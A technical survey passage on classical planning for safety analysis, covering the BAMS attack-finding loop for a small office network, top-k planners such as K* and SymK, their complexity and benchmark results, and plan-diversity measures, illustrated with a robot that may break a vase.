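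The test scenario is a small office with four computers, a firewall between two parts of the network, an insider called Bob, an ordinary user called Greg and an administrator called Adam. Bob's goal is a single fact, that he knows the contents of a secret document. The office has several weaknesses, including gullible coworkers, but the model doesn't specify how to combine them into an attack.

The team chose this approach over other methods, which started from a hierarchy of attack stages written by an expert. In the team's companion paper, *Automated Vulnerability Analysis Using AI Planning*, Harp, Gohde and colleagues object that such a hierarchy reproduces its author's blind spots. A planner given only each action's requirements and effects can combine actions in ways that nobody pictured.

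### Find, block and plan again

The team used the planner in a loop:

1. The planner finds a plan that gets Bob the document.
2. The analyst reads the plan and chooses a countermeasure that makes it impossible. In the model, this means changing one or two lines.
3. The planner runs again on the changed model.
4. The loop stops when the planner reports that no plan exists.

In the first attack, Bob intercepted the administrator's password. After the team changed the firewall, he read the document over Greg's shoulder in the next plan. When they took away his access to Greg's office, he broke into Greg's computer instead. The planner found seven attacks before the safeguards were sufficient. The team then made Adam a second malicious insider, and the planner found two more attacks, both of which needed Adam's help.

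The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps. The slowest took 4.77 seconds to find, and the others took between 0.67 and 1.62 seconds.

The loop can find a long attack before a shorter one. The first attack it found had 28 steps, although reading over Greg's shoulder took only 18 and was already possible. This can happen because the planner, Metric-FF, looks for a plan quickly and doesn't guarantee a short one. The loop can also miss attacks. Locking Bob out of Greg's office blocks every other plan that requires him to enter it, so the analyst never sees those plans. Missing them doesn't matter for securing the office, but it would matter to someone who wanted to predict what Bob might do.

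The team reports no comparison with experts who examined the same office without a planner. The study therefore shows that the loop works on a realistic small model, but not how many of the nine attacks people would have missed.

### How the method scales

Before it searches, Metric-FF generates the ground actions, which are copies of each action with particular objects in its slots. An action with nine slots and three candidates for each has $3^9 = 19{,}683$ copies. To reduce this number, the team split large actions into as many as six smaller ones that have to run in sequence. In one example, they replaced a nine-slot action with two actions of five and six slots, which have $3^5 + 3^6 = 972$ copies if each slot has three candidates. But one move by the attacker then counts as two steps, so the length of a plan partly reflects how the modeller divided up the actions. This would also affect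 a planner that ranks plans by number of steps.

In the scaling test, Boddy and colleagues added objects until there was a minimum number of every type.

| Minimum of each type | Objects | Ground actions | Seconds to find a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 7,433 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 116 | 11,720 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 172 | 62,074 | 6.73 |
| 10 | 231 | 199,932 | 157.13 |

The number of objects less than tripled, while the number of ground actions grew 27-fold. In the largest problem, the computer ran out of memory and had to use its disk, which accounts for much of the final jump in running time. The planner spent most of the total time preparing the actions and little of it searching for the plan.

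A version of the problem became a standard benchmark three years later. According to the International Planning Competition's *IPC-2008 Domains* page, the organisers left it out of the contest for lowest-cost plans because the tasks were so large. In the contest that accepted any valid plan and gave more points for lower-cost ones, the winning planner, LAMA, scored 29.92 out of 30 on these tasks, while four other planners scored zero. Tasks like these would probably have been very difficult for a top-k planner at the time, because it has to guarantee the order of costs as well as find plans.

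### What "no plan" proves

Metric-FF starts with hill climbing, which follows one promising path and can get stuck even when a plan exists. If that fails, it switches to best-first search, which keeps track of the alternatives. This second search is complete, meaning that if it finishes without finding a plan, there isn't one, but it may have to go through every reachable state to establish this. The 44-step attack took longest partly because hill climbing failed and the planner had to switch to best-first search.

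The final "no plan" therefore proves that, in the model, no sequence of the 56 actions, however long, gets Bob the document. Showing an analyst a thousand different attacks would not prove this, because there could always be another one.

A proof that the model contains no attack establishes much less about a real office. The proof for Bob assumed that Adam was loyal, and dropping that assumption immediately produced two more attacks. Hoffmann, who wrote Metric-FF, warns that an analyst can't conclude "proved safety" when a model contains no attack. The conclusion would follow if the model allowed everything that the real system allows, even if it also allowed some impossible things. Hoffmann considers such a model infeasible for modern networks, which are too large and change too quickly.

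A modeller can also easily leave out an attack by accident. Boddy and colleagues give the example of a new action that lets an attacker recover secrets that programs have left on a disk. After adding it, the modeller has to go back through the existing actions and record which of them leave secrets there. If the modeller forgets one, the planner can miss a real attack and still correctly report that the model has no plan. The team experimented with general rules from which a program could work out such consequences. For example, a modeller could state once that a key in somebody's hand is no longer in the room, instead of repeating this in every action that involves picking something up.

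Harp and colleagues suggest a way to explore undiscovered weaknesses. The analyst adds a placeholder action that takes over a program, without specifying how, and the planner shows what an attacker could do with that program.

### How much detail a model needs

The BAMS team chose an intermediate level of detail, at which a plan shows that a weakness might exist but doesn't prove it. In a very coarse model, the attacker takes control of the server and then reads the document, which is a valid plan but gives the analyst no useful information. In a very detailed model, plans consist of individual network messages. These plans are harder to find and tedious to read, and even a small change to the network means reworking the model.

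The experts thought this level was right but the model was too small. They estimated informally that a real-world version would need a model about ten times larger, mostly because it would have more kinds of actions, facts and objects. Plans would also be longer, about twice as long according to one passage of the paper and two to five times as long according to another. Boddy and colleagues thought both increases looked feasible but had not yet achieved them.

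Choosing which details to model is easier when the harm is known. The experts could ask of any fact whether it might help someone get the document. A modeller worried about unknown side effects has no such test, and might leave the vase in the hall out of a model about moving between rooms.

### Automating the loop

In BAMS, a person chose each countermeasure after seeing one attack. This can waste effort, because a later attack may reveal a single fix that would have blocked several earlier ones. *Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) automated the loop and removed this problem. The program starts with an empty list of attacks. In each round, it chooses the countermeasures that best balance cost against damage, given the attacks found so far. A planner then finds the attacker's best plan against those countermeasures. If this plan is better for the attacker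 than the response the program had predicted, the program adds it to the list and chooses all the countermeasures again. Otherwise, the program stops.

When plan length is limited, the number of plans is finite, so the process always ends. If the last check uses a planner that guarantees the best plan, the resulting defence is optimal for the model. It may still allow some attacks if blocking them would cost more than the damage they do. Letchford and Vorobeychik tested the method on 20 planning tasks that they adapted from the 2006 IPC, with 46 to 490 attacker actions. With a fast planner generating the attacks, all but one of the tasks took between 10 and 100 seconds.

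In *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*, Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2017) also look for the best combination of fixes within a budget, but they consider how likely an attack is to succeed. They derive most of the model from network scans and public vulnerability databases, so a person has to supply only the network's layout. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to turn written vulnerability descriptions into planning models.

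Choosing fixes to hinder an attacker, as in the work of Letchford and Vorobeychik and of Speicher and colleagues, is a form of Stackelberg planning. The BAMS team worked out by hand whether the defender has any plan that leaves the attacker with none. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*, Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as ordinary planning. If both players' plans must be fairly short, however, the defender's problem is harder than ordinary planning, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

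### Why a longer list may contain nothing new

The BAMS team also wanted to generate many attacks at once, so that an analyst could look for a step that many of them share and concentrate the defences there. The team left this as future work and described two difficulties that apply to any list of plans.

Plans can differ in ways nobody cares about. For instance, two attacks may be identical except for the number the computer assigns to a running program. Harp and colleagues considered it an open problem to group plans by how they work.

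The other is padding. Metric-FF is a forward planner, which starts from the initial state and adds one action at a time. The actions don't have to contribute to the goal. Suppose the shortest plan has $n$ steps and the next one that works differently has $n + k$. A forward planner that keeps searching after the first plan will insert every irrelevant action wherever it fits, producing plans with $n + 1$ steps. It will then insert pairs of irrelevant actions, and so on until it reaches $n + k$ steps.

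The vase task already contains a padded plan. P4 adds "store vase" to the start of P3, the walk through D and E, although the vase isn't on that route. There is only one such plan because the robot can store the vase only once, and only in A.

A slightly more complex building makes this much worse. Suppose it has ten lamps, each of which the robot can switch on once, from anywhere. The robot can switch on a lamp before, between or after the two steps of P1, the plan that breaks the vase. This gives $3 \times 10 = 30$ padded plans with three steps, and switching on two lamps gives another 540 with four. Suppose also that the way round has one more room, so the harmless route takes four steps. It would appear anywhere from 33rd to 613th in a list ordered by length. All the other plans would go through the hall, and they would differ in substance only in whether the robot stored the vase first.

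Padding also causes false alarms in a search for side effects. If the robot could knock over a mug in A, the list would include a plan in which it knocks over the mug and then walks round through D and E. This plan is valid and harmful, but it is not evidence that a robot trying to reach C would touch the mug.

Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, measured the problem on five benchmarks, including the security tasks that grew out of the 2005 study. They asked several planners for up to 1,000 plans per task, then discarded plans that only padded or reordered another plan in the set. On the security tasks, one algorithm that rewarded difference found 4,023 plans, of which 563 remained. One version of the researchers' own algorithm, in which part of the search favoured plans as different as possible from earlier ones, found 30,000 plans for 30 tasks,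 of which only 30 remained. When they changed that part to put closeness to the goal first and difference second, 1,078 of 19,876 remained. Adding useless actions is an easy way to make a plan look different, so a planner that pursues difference alone may produce many padded plans.

Even this filter misses some padding, because it removes a padded plan only if the shorter version is also in the set. It would accept P4 if the set didn't include P3. The planner LPG-diffmax returned 1,152 security plans, and all passed the filter. But in another benchmark, about moving crates, a valid plan made from the same actions was on average only 53% as long as the one the planner returned.

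The find-and-block loop largely avoids this problem. Locking Greg's office removes the plan the analyst has just seen and every padded version of it. In the building with ten lamps, forbidding a broken vase likewise removes P1 and all its variants. Forbidding only the exact sequence would leave the variants, so a planner that automatically forbids its own earlier plans has to rule out more than their exact sequences.

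Roberts, Howe and colleagues followed up the 2005 work with a home-security project, described in *Using Planning for a Personalized Security Agent* (2012). They wanted to find alternative attacks without editing the model by hand, so their planner heavily penalised each action it had already used in the same state. It found 244 plans for 25 of the competition's security tasks, and 158 remained after the researchers removed padded and reordered ones.

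### When the goal is harmless

A person could also use the loop to find side effects, but the job would be harder. Every plan the planner returned in the 2005 study was an attack, so the analysts never had to decide whether a plan was harmful. When the goal is "in C", the planner returns both harmful and harmless plans, and somebody has to notice when a step breaks the vase.

The stopping rule also has to change, because "no plan" means success in security but an impossible job for the robot. The person would have to stop at the first acceptable plan. If P1 comes first, they see the damage, forbid it and continue. If P3 comes first, they accept it and never learn that the stated goal permits breaking the vase. That is fine if the robot then follows P3, but the vase is at risk if they reuse the goal with another planner or on a day when the door between D and E is locked.

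Once somebody suspects a particular harm, they can turn it into a security problem by making it part of the planner's goal. Given the goal "in C and broken", a planner returns P1. After a repair, such as a barrier in front of the vase, a complete search can prove that no such plan remains in the model. The 2005 study dealt with this kind of problem, in which people know what they want to prevent but not how it might happen. They can't write such a goal for an unforeseen side effect because they don't yet know what to prevent.

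## Top-k planners: listing the cheapest plans in order

The find-and-block loop returned attacks in no particular order, so a 28-step attack came before an 18-step one. A top-k planner never leaves out a plan that is cheaper than one it lists. It also doesn't need a person to choose a countermeasure after each plan.

### How planners build an exact list

The method closest to the 2005 loop finds the cheapest plan, forbids exactly that plan and searches again. Katz and colleagues, who published it in 2018, forbid a plan by rewriting the task to exclude that plan and keep all the others. They add a variable that records whether the robot is still following the forbidden plan step by step. The variable starts as true and becomes permanently false when the robot first departs from the plan. The new goal requires it to be false.

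In the vase task, the first search returns P1, which crosses the hall and breaks the vase. Rewriting the task increases the number of actions from seven to 11, because each of P1's two actions needs three copies: one for following P1, one for departing from it and one for having departed earlier. A robot that repeats P1 still reaches C, but the variable is still true, so the robot doesn't meet the new goal. If it stores the vase or goes to D instead, it has departed from P1 and can continue in any way the original task allows. The second search returns P2 or P3, the third returns the other one, and the fourth returns P4. A fifth search finds nothing, which proves there are only four plans.

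The task grows with every forbidden plan, and the planner has to solve the larger task after each one. To run fewer searches, Katz and colleagues derive more plans from each one they find by reordering its steps and swapping objects that are interchangeable in the model. They then forbid the whole batch at once.

An algorithm called K\* avoids starting again for each plan. It alternates between two searches. The first is A\*, a standard method that uses estimates of the remaining cost to decide which states to explore, and that records the cheapest known route to each. The second, Eppstein's algorithm, lists routes to the goal by the detours they contain. A detour is a step that isn't on the recorded route to the state it leads to. If $g(s)$ is the cost of the recorded route to state $s$, then a detour of cost $c$ from $u$ to $v$ adds

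$$\delta(u,v) = g(u) + c - g(v)$$

to the total. The cost of a plan is the cost of the cheapest plan plus the extra cost of each of its detours.

K\* needs a single final state, so the planner adds a free "finish" action that the robot can take once it is in C. In the vase task, P1 has no detours and costs 2. P2 and P3 each have one detour, the finish action itself, because they reach the final state one step later than P1. P4 has that detour and a second one, because it takes four steps to reach the state "in C, vase stored", which P2 reaches in three. P4 therefore costs $2 + 1 + 1 = 4$. K\* outputs a plan only when A\*'s estimates show that no unexplored route could be cheaper. Sohrabi and colleagues built their planner TK\* on K\*. On their hypothesis-generation tasks, TK\* found 50 or 1,000 plans at least as fast as two leading planners found one.

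Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel (2020), in *Symbolic Top-k Planning*, introduced a third method, SymK, which searches through sets of states instead of single ones. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a logical formula that is true of exactly the states in the set. From the initial state, it computes all the states that the robot can reach at each successive cost. The vase task has so few states that we can write the sets out:

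| Cost | States (robot's position, vase) | Plans completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, standing | |
| 1 | A, stored; hall, broken; D, standing | |
| 2 | hall, stored; D, stored; E, standing; C, broken | P1 |
| 3 | E, stored; C, standing; C, stored | P2, P3 |
| 4 | C, stored | P4 |

Whenever a set contains a goal state, SymK works backwards through the earlier sets and reconstructs every plan that leads to it. An ordinary symbolic planner would miss P4, because it would discard the state in the last row, which P2 already reached at a cost of 3. SymK keeps repeated states. It stops when it has $k$ plans, or when the states left to expand can't lead to a new plan.

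### What the order means for finding harm

Whether a harmful plan gets onto the list depends on how many plans are cheaper. A harmful plan that costs $c$ is certain to appear if $k$ is at least the number of plans that cost $c$ or less, and it can't appear if $k$ is no larger than the number of plans that cost less than $c$. For values of $k$ in between, whether it appears depends on how the planner breaks ties.

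A top-k list is therefore good at exposing harmful shortcuts. P1 comes first because it is the cheapest plan, which is also why an ordinary planner would choose it. Harms that take extra effort are harder to find this way. For example, a robot in DESPITE reheats food that is already at the right temperature. That plan comes after every cheaper one, so someone who asks for too few plans never sees it.

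If a list contains no harmful plans, any harmful plan in the model must cost at least as much as the last plan listed. If the last plan also costs more than the first, the list contains all the cheapest plans, so an agent that always takes a cheapest plan will follow one on the list. In the vase task, $k = 2$ is enough, since P1 costs 2 and the next plan costs 3. The delivery problem has 6,602,112 equally short plans, so a list that included them all would be too long for a person to read.

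Zero-cost actions can prevent a top-k planner from ever getting past the lowest-cost plans. In an IPC domain about lifts, passengers can get in and out at zero cost, so infinitely many plans have the lowest cost. Speck and colleagues report that, for the first task in this domain, SymK's shortest plan had 14 actions and its longest had 20,012, both with a cost of 42. We would expect these lengths if each of 10,000 plans added one more pointless entry and exit to the one before, because $14 + 2 \times 9{,}999 = 20{,}012$.

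### Is a list harder to find than one plan?

Speck and colleagues studied a yes-or-no version of this problem, deciding whether a task has at least $k$ different plans with at most $\ell$ steps. They proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Deciding whether even one such plan exists is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure asking for more plans makes the problem no harder.

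The result is different when plans must be fairly short, meaning that $\ell$ can grow only polynomially with the size of the task. Deciding whether one such plan exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", in this case by running the plan. Deciding whether $k$ such plans exist is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class PP. These problems amount to asking whether more than half of a vast number of possibilities pass a quick check, so solving them can require a kind of counting. If the question about $k$ plans were in NP, many classes of problems believed to differ in difficulty would turn out to be the same, which researchers consider very unlikely.

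Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, takes this to indicate that top-k planning is much harder in practice than ordinary planning. That seems too strong for the lists people want, because the difficulty comes from enormous values of $k$. When $k$ is 1,000, a computer can quickly check a list of 1,000 short plans, so deciding whether that many exist is still in NP.

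Experiments support this. Speck and colleagues ran SymK on 2,242 IPC tasks, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. It solved 1,293 when they asked for one plan and 1,232 when they asked for 10,000, a drop of less than 5%. One reason is that the tasks have so many plans. Together, the planners in the comparison could show for only 41 tasks that fewer than 10,000 plans exist.

### Ten steps in any order

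Many of those plans differ only in the order of their steps. If a job has ten steps that don't affect one another, the robot can do them in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders. All of these orders cost the same and end in the same state, so a list of 1,000 plans may contain only reorderings of the same ten steps.

Suppose the robot in the vase task also has to switch on ten lamps in room A before it leaves. The cheapest plans now have 12 steps, with the ten lamps switched on in any order, followed by the two steps of P1. There are 10! = 3,628,800 of these plans, and they all break the vase and come first on any top-k list. Someone reading the first 1,000 would discover the harm immediately but never see an alternative. If crossing the hall were harmless and going round caused the damage, the same reader would see 1,000 harmless plans and might conclude that nothing can go wrong.

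The number of cheapest plans can grow quickly. In the gripper domain, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. With four balls, there are 24 ways to pick up the first two, 2 orders for putting them down, 4 ways to pick up the other two and 2 orders for putting those down. That makes 384 cheapest plans, all with the same two trips. Katz and colleagues show that their method can derive all of them from a single plan by reordering steps and swapping balls or grippers. In their experiments, one version of the planner found 10,000 plans for each of the 20 gripper tasks, using only about one search per task on average.

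### Leaving out near-duplicates

Planning researchers have proposed several ways to shorten such lists. Katz, Lee and Sohrabi (2024) show in *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* that these methods fit a single definition. A list may omit a plan within the cost bound only if a plan on the list can stand in for it, and each method has its own rule for when one plan can stand in for another. The choice of rule is critical when looking for side effects, because the list may omit a harmful plan if a harmless one can stand in for it.

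Loopless planning leaves out plans that visit the same state more than once. This would remove the repeated boarding in the lift task, but not the reordered lamps. It would also keep P4, because storing the vase produces a new state. Removing a loop doesn't change where a plan ends, but harm can occur inside the loop. Suppose the robot rolls into a nursery, wakes a baby and rolls out again. If the model has no fluent for the sleeping baby, the robot ends in the same modeled state it started from, so a loopless list leaves out the visit. Speck notes that plans with loops can matter when the model is incomplete or the user's preferences aren't fully known.

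Subset top-quality planning leaves out a plan if a listed plan uses only some of its actions. P3 can therefore replace P4, which is the same plan with padding. This rule excludes padded plans in general, but it also hides any harm the padding causes, such as the robot needlessly knocking over a mug.

Unordered top-quality planning handles the lamps with a different rule, counting two plans as equivalent if they use the same actions the same number of times. With a bound of 13 steps, the task with ten lamps has 47,174,400 plans, but an unordered list needs only three, one each for P1, P2 and P3 with the lamps added. In *Top-Quality Planning*, Katz and colleagues report that their approach solved 41% more tasks than a method based on a top-k planner at finding all the cheapest plans, and 69% more with a bound of 120% of the lowest cost. *K∗ and Partial Order Reduction for Top-Quality Planning*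 (Katz and Lee, 2023) later improved on this by having K\* skip redundant orders during the search.

But sometimes the order of actions decides whether harm occurs. Suppose a robot has to mop the kitchen and take out a leaky rubbish bag. In the model, mopping adds the fluent "floor clean" and taking out the rubbish deletes it. The goal is only "mopped" and "rubbish out". Both orders are valid and cost the same, but if the robot mops first, the floor ends up dirty. A list that ignores the order of actions needs to include only one of these plans, which may be the one that leaves the floor clean.

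Here the model includes the harm, so it would help to use a stricter rule that counts two plans as equivalent only if they also end in the same state. The 2024 definition allows such a rule. If the model leaves out the leak, the two plans end in the same modeled state, and the stricter rule still counts them as equivalent. A person who knows about the bag could still spot the problem, but only if both orders are on the list.

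*Some Orders Are Important* (Katz, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise called partially ordered top-quality planning, partly because preconditions and effects can be missing. The user names the actions whose order matters, and the planner may merge two plans only if they use the same actions and keep the named ones in the same order. For the experiments, the researchers chose these actions by hand in each of 52 IPC domains, such as taking samples and taking images in a domain about planetary rovers. The aim was to find all the cheapest plans that weren't equivalent. Within 30 minutes and 3.5 GB of memory, a planner that generated every plan and then filtered the list solved 450 of 1,555 tasks, while two versions that skipped unimportant orders during the search each solved 516. In the most extreme case, the list shrank from about 4 million plans to 8.

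This would solve the kitchen example if the user named mopping and taking out the rubbish. But a user who named those two would already suspect that their order matters, and the list was supposed to make that kind of foresight unnecessary.

Symmetry raises a similar problem. If two trucks are identical in the model, swapping them in a plan gives another plan that looks equivalent. But one of the real trucks may leak oil, and a list that shows only one plan from each such pair could leave out the leaking truck. Planners can use symmetry safely if they restore the missing plans afterwards. Katz and Lee, in *K∗ Search over Orbit Space for Top-k Planning*, let K\* search a smaller graph in which one state represents all states symmetric to it. They prove that each path to the goal in this graph corresponds to exactly one plan for the original task, so the planner can translate the paths back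 without losing any plans.

The 2024 definition also makes it possible to check a finished list. A checker forbids every listed plan, along with all the plans it stands in for, and then tries to prove that no other plan has a cost at or below the bound. Someone who receives a list from a developer could therefore confirm that it is complete without trusting the planner that made it. The check establishes completeness only for the model and the chosen rule. In the kitchen example, a complete unordered list would pass even though it omits the plan that leaves the floor dirty.

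### Results on the competition's tasks

All three methods were tested by their developers on IPC tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The table gives coverage, the number of tasks for which a planner found $k$ plans or proved that fewer exist. Each figure is for the method's best version in the experiment, where the paper reports one.

| Experiment | Tasks | Memory | $k$ | Forbidding plans | K\* | SymK |
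|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues (2018) | 1,667 | 2 GB | 10,000 | 423 | 452 | |
| Speck and colleagues (2020) | 2,242 | 4 GB | 10,000 | 503 | | 1,232 |
| Lee and colleagues (2023) | 1,827 | 8 GB | 1,000 | 633 | 921 | 892 |
| Katz and Lee (2023) | 1,827 | 8 GB | 1,000 | 652 | 1,022 | 892 |

Task sets and memory limits differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In 2018, forbidding plans was the best method up to $k = 4{,}320$ and solved 927 tasks at $k = 10$, while K\* did better for larger $k$. SymK later outperformed both.

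K\* returned to the lead in 2023, when Lee, Katz and Sohrabi showed in *On K∗ Search for Top-k Planning* that earlier versions had made poor use of the algorithm. They simplified its data structures and let it use more accurate estimates of the remaining cost. The new version solved only 13 fewer tasks at $k = 1{,}000$ than at $k = 1$, so finding the other 999 plans took little extra effort after the first. Adding symmetry raised the number of tasks solved to 1,022. That version still solved fewer tasks than SymK in 20 of the 65 domains, so the best choice depends on the task. For fewer than five plans, forbidding them one by one solved the most tasks.

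More recent work has mostly applied these planners. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2026) uses SymK to generate five plans for each goal in a dataset. The paper calls SymK the state-of-the-art top-k planner, although K\* with symmetry had higher coverage in the 2023 comparison, both at $k = 5$ and for longer lists. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) instead counts plans without listing them.

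The IPC seems never to have had a track for sets of plans. Developers of top-k planners take tasks from its track for finding a single lowest-cost plan, and choose $k$, the memory limit and the domains themselves. There is also no agreed rule for when two plans are different enough to count separately. In all four experiments in the table, a planner gets full credit for a task even if every plan it returns has the same steps in a different order.

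## The Forbid Iterative experiments: choosing plans that differ, and measuring difference

A top-k planner can return 1,000 orderings of the same ten steps and still be correct. Diverse planners instead look for plans that differ from one another, so that a short list covers more of the plan space. Katz and Sohrabi built one called Forbid Iterative, which first collects many plans and then picks a few that differ. In 2020 they compared it with earlier diverse planners. The final list depends heavily on how the program measures difference, and the usual measures compare actions or states and don't account for harm.

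### Varied plans for unknown preferences

Nguyen and colleagues, whose work Klassen and colleagues built on in their safety proposal, consider a user whose preferences the planner doesn't know. A longer list of plans is more likely to include one the user likes, but it takes longer to compute, and the user may not be able to read it all. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want a small set that is as likely as possible to contain a plan the user likes.

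Nguyen and colleagues argue for variety by first sorting all the plans into layers, with the user's favourites at the top. In one example, the top layer has two plans, the next has two and the bottom has one. If two randomly chosen plans come from the same layer, the chance that they include a favourite is 1/2. If they come from different layers, it is 3/4. The planner has no access to the layers, so Nguyen and colleagues assume that plans with different actions, states or causal structure are less likely to be equally preferred.

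This assumption is less convincing for side effects, because a single step can make an acceptable plan disastrous, and two plans with no steps in common can be equally harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues use a different method when the user can say what matters but not how much. Suppose the user wants to minimise $w \times \text{time} + (1-w) \times \text{cost}$, but nobody knows the weight $w$, which is between 0 and 1. In an example with seven plans, only three are ever the best choice:

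| Time | Cost | Best when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | below 2/3 |
| 7 | 15 | between 2/3 and 10/13 |
| 4 | 25 | above 10/13 |

The planner can leave out the other four plans because no value of $w$ would make this user choose them. The same method could handle damage as a third quantity, but someone would first have to think of the damage and add it to the formula.

### Four measures of difference

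Each measure below gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and the plan distance is 1 minus the similarity. Katz and Sohrabi's main experiment uses three of them: stability, state and uniqueness.

*Stability* compares the sets of actions in two plans and ignores their order. If $A(\pi)$ is the set of actions in plan $\pi$, then

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{stability}}(\pi,\pi') = \frac{|A(\pi)\cap A(\pi')|}{|A(\pi)\cup A(\pi')|}.$$

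P1, which breaks the vase, and P2, which stores it first, contain four distinct actions in total and share only "leave hall". Their similarity is 1/4, so their distance is 0.75.

*State similarity* compares the states that the two plans reach after one step, two steps and so on. If the longer plan has $k$ steps and the shorter one has $k'$, then

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{state}}(\pi,\pi') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k'} \frac{|s_i\cap s'_i|}{|s_i\cup s'_i|},$$

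where $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the states after step $i$. Any steps that the longer plan takes after the shorter one has ended add nothing to the similarity.

*Uniqueness*, which Roberts and colleagues introduced to detect padded and reordered plans, has only two values:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{\text{uniqueness}}(\pi,\pi') = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A(\pi)\subseteq A(\pi') \text{ or } A(\pi')\subseteq A(\pi),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

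Nguyen and colleagues also compare *causal links*. A link records that one action makes a fact true and another action requires it. In P2, for example, storing the vase makes "stored" true, and entering the cleared hall requires it. They use the stability formula with links in place of actions. The initial state counts as a dummy action that supplies facts, and the goal as one that requires them.

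The table shows the distances for the vase task. In P3 the agent walks through D and E, and in P4 it needlessly stores the vase before taking the same walk.

| Pair | Stability | State | Causal links | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| P1, P3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P1, P4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P2, P3 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| P2, P4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1 |
| P3, P4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

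The measures differ most on P3 and P4. The two count as the same plan under uniqueness and are close under stability, but by state they are as different as two plans can be. P4 begins with an extra step, so it is always one room behind P3, and the vase is in the cupboard instead of the hall. The two plans therefore never have a fluent in common after the same number of steps. Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, criticise earlier measures for lacking a theoretical basis and for sometimes giving inconsistent results on the same plans.

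Nguyen and colleagues compared the action, state and causal-link measures on six delivery problems by requiring a minimum distance between every two plans in a set. Requiring different actions was the hardest, with their planner finding such sets for 237 combinations of set size and minimum distance, compared with 462 for states and 565 for causal links. Plans chosen for different actions also tended to differ in other ways, with state distances averaging 1.26 times the action distances. When plans were chosen for different states, the action distances were about half the state distances. This is a good reason to prefer the action measure if the goal is general variety.

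### Distance between actions is not distance between harms

By stability, P2 and P3 are as different as two plans can be, so a list of two may leave out P1, the plan that breaks the vase. Choosing by the state measure would rule out that pair but could select P3 and P4, which also leave the vase unbroken. Asking for three plans solves the problem in this task because P1, P2 and P3 are the most varied set of three by stability, but this works only because there are so few plans to choose from.

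In longer plans, a single harmful step has little effect on the distance. If two plans have $n$ different actions each and share all but one, their stability distance is $2/(n+1)$. Suppose a robot tidies a kitchen in 30 steps, and the only choice is whether it shuts a knife in a drawer or leaves it where a child can reach it. The two plans are about 0.06 apart, so showing both would add little variety by this measure. If the user required a minimum distance of 0.15, the lowest that Katz and Sohrabi tested, the planner couldn't return both.

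Trivial variations can produce much larger distances. In the building with ten lamps, one plan could include switching on five of them during the walk through D and E, and another could include switching on the other five. Those plans are 0.77 apart, further than the plan that breaks the vase is from the plan that stores it. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a standard benchmark about moving crates, in which two 15-step plans are identical except that one uses truck 0 throughout and the other uses truck 1. Their stability distance is 0.75, the same as between P1 and P2.

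Researchers have proposed measures that ignore such superficial differences. Bryce's *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* (2014) compares plans by the disjunctive landmarks they satisfy. A disjunctive landmark is a set of alternatives, at least one of which every plan must achieve. In the vase task, every plan must pass through either the hall or D. Comparing plans by this landmark alone would treat P3 and P4 as the same, which is what we want, but it would also treat P1 and P2 as the same, because both go through the hall.

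Goldman and Kuter measure how surprising one plan is to someone who has seen the other. In theory, this is a matter of how short a computer program could reproduce the second plan given the first. No algorithm can compute that in general, so they approximate it with ordinary data compression. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of plan $x$ written as text, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the distance is

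$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}.$$

Replacing truck 0 with truck 1 throughout a plan adds little new information, so this distance should be small. But replacing "drawer" with "table" in one step of the kitchen plan adds even less. Goldman and Kuter report strengths and weaknesses for every measure they tested, including their own.

Abdelwahed and colleagues propose two measures, one of which compares when each plan achieves each part of the goal. It correctly treats the two truck plans as identical. But side effects are by definition changes outside the goal, so this measure can't detect them. P2 and P3 both reach C on their third step and count as identical, although only P2 moves the vase. If crossing the hall took one more step, P1 and P3 would count as identical too.

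### Solve, forbid, repeat, choose

Forbid Iterative works with any of these measures because it finds the plans before it compares them. It proceeds as follows.

1. An ordinary planner finds a plan, which doesn't have to be the cheapest.
2. The program adds the variants it can get by swapping objects that are interchangeable in the model.
3. It pools the actions of all the plans found so far, recording how many times a plan may use each one.
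4. It rewrites the original task so that the next plan has to go outside the pool, either by using a new action or by using a pooled action more often than the pool allows.
5. After collecting enough plans, it chooses $k$ of them that differ.

The rewritten task uses the same kind of variable that forbids a single plan in top-k planning, plus a counter for each pooled action. It rules out far more plans, including every reordering of a plan, because Forbid Iterative doesn't have to list the lowest-cost plans. Katz and Sohrabi argue that the time is better spent looking for plans with different actions. Like other lists that ignore order, the resulting list may never reveal a harm that depends on the order of the steps.

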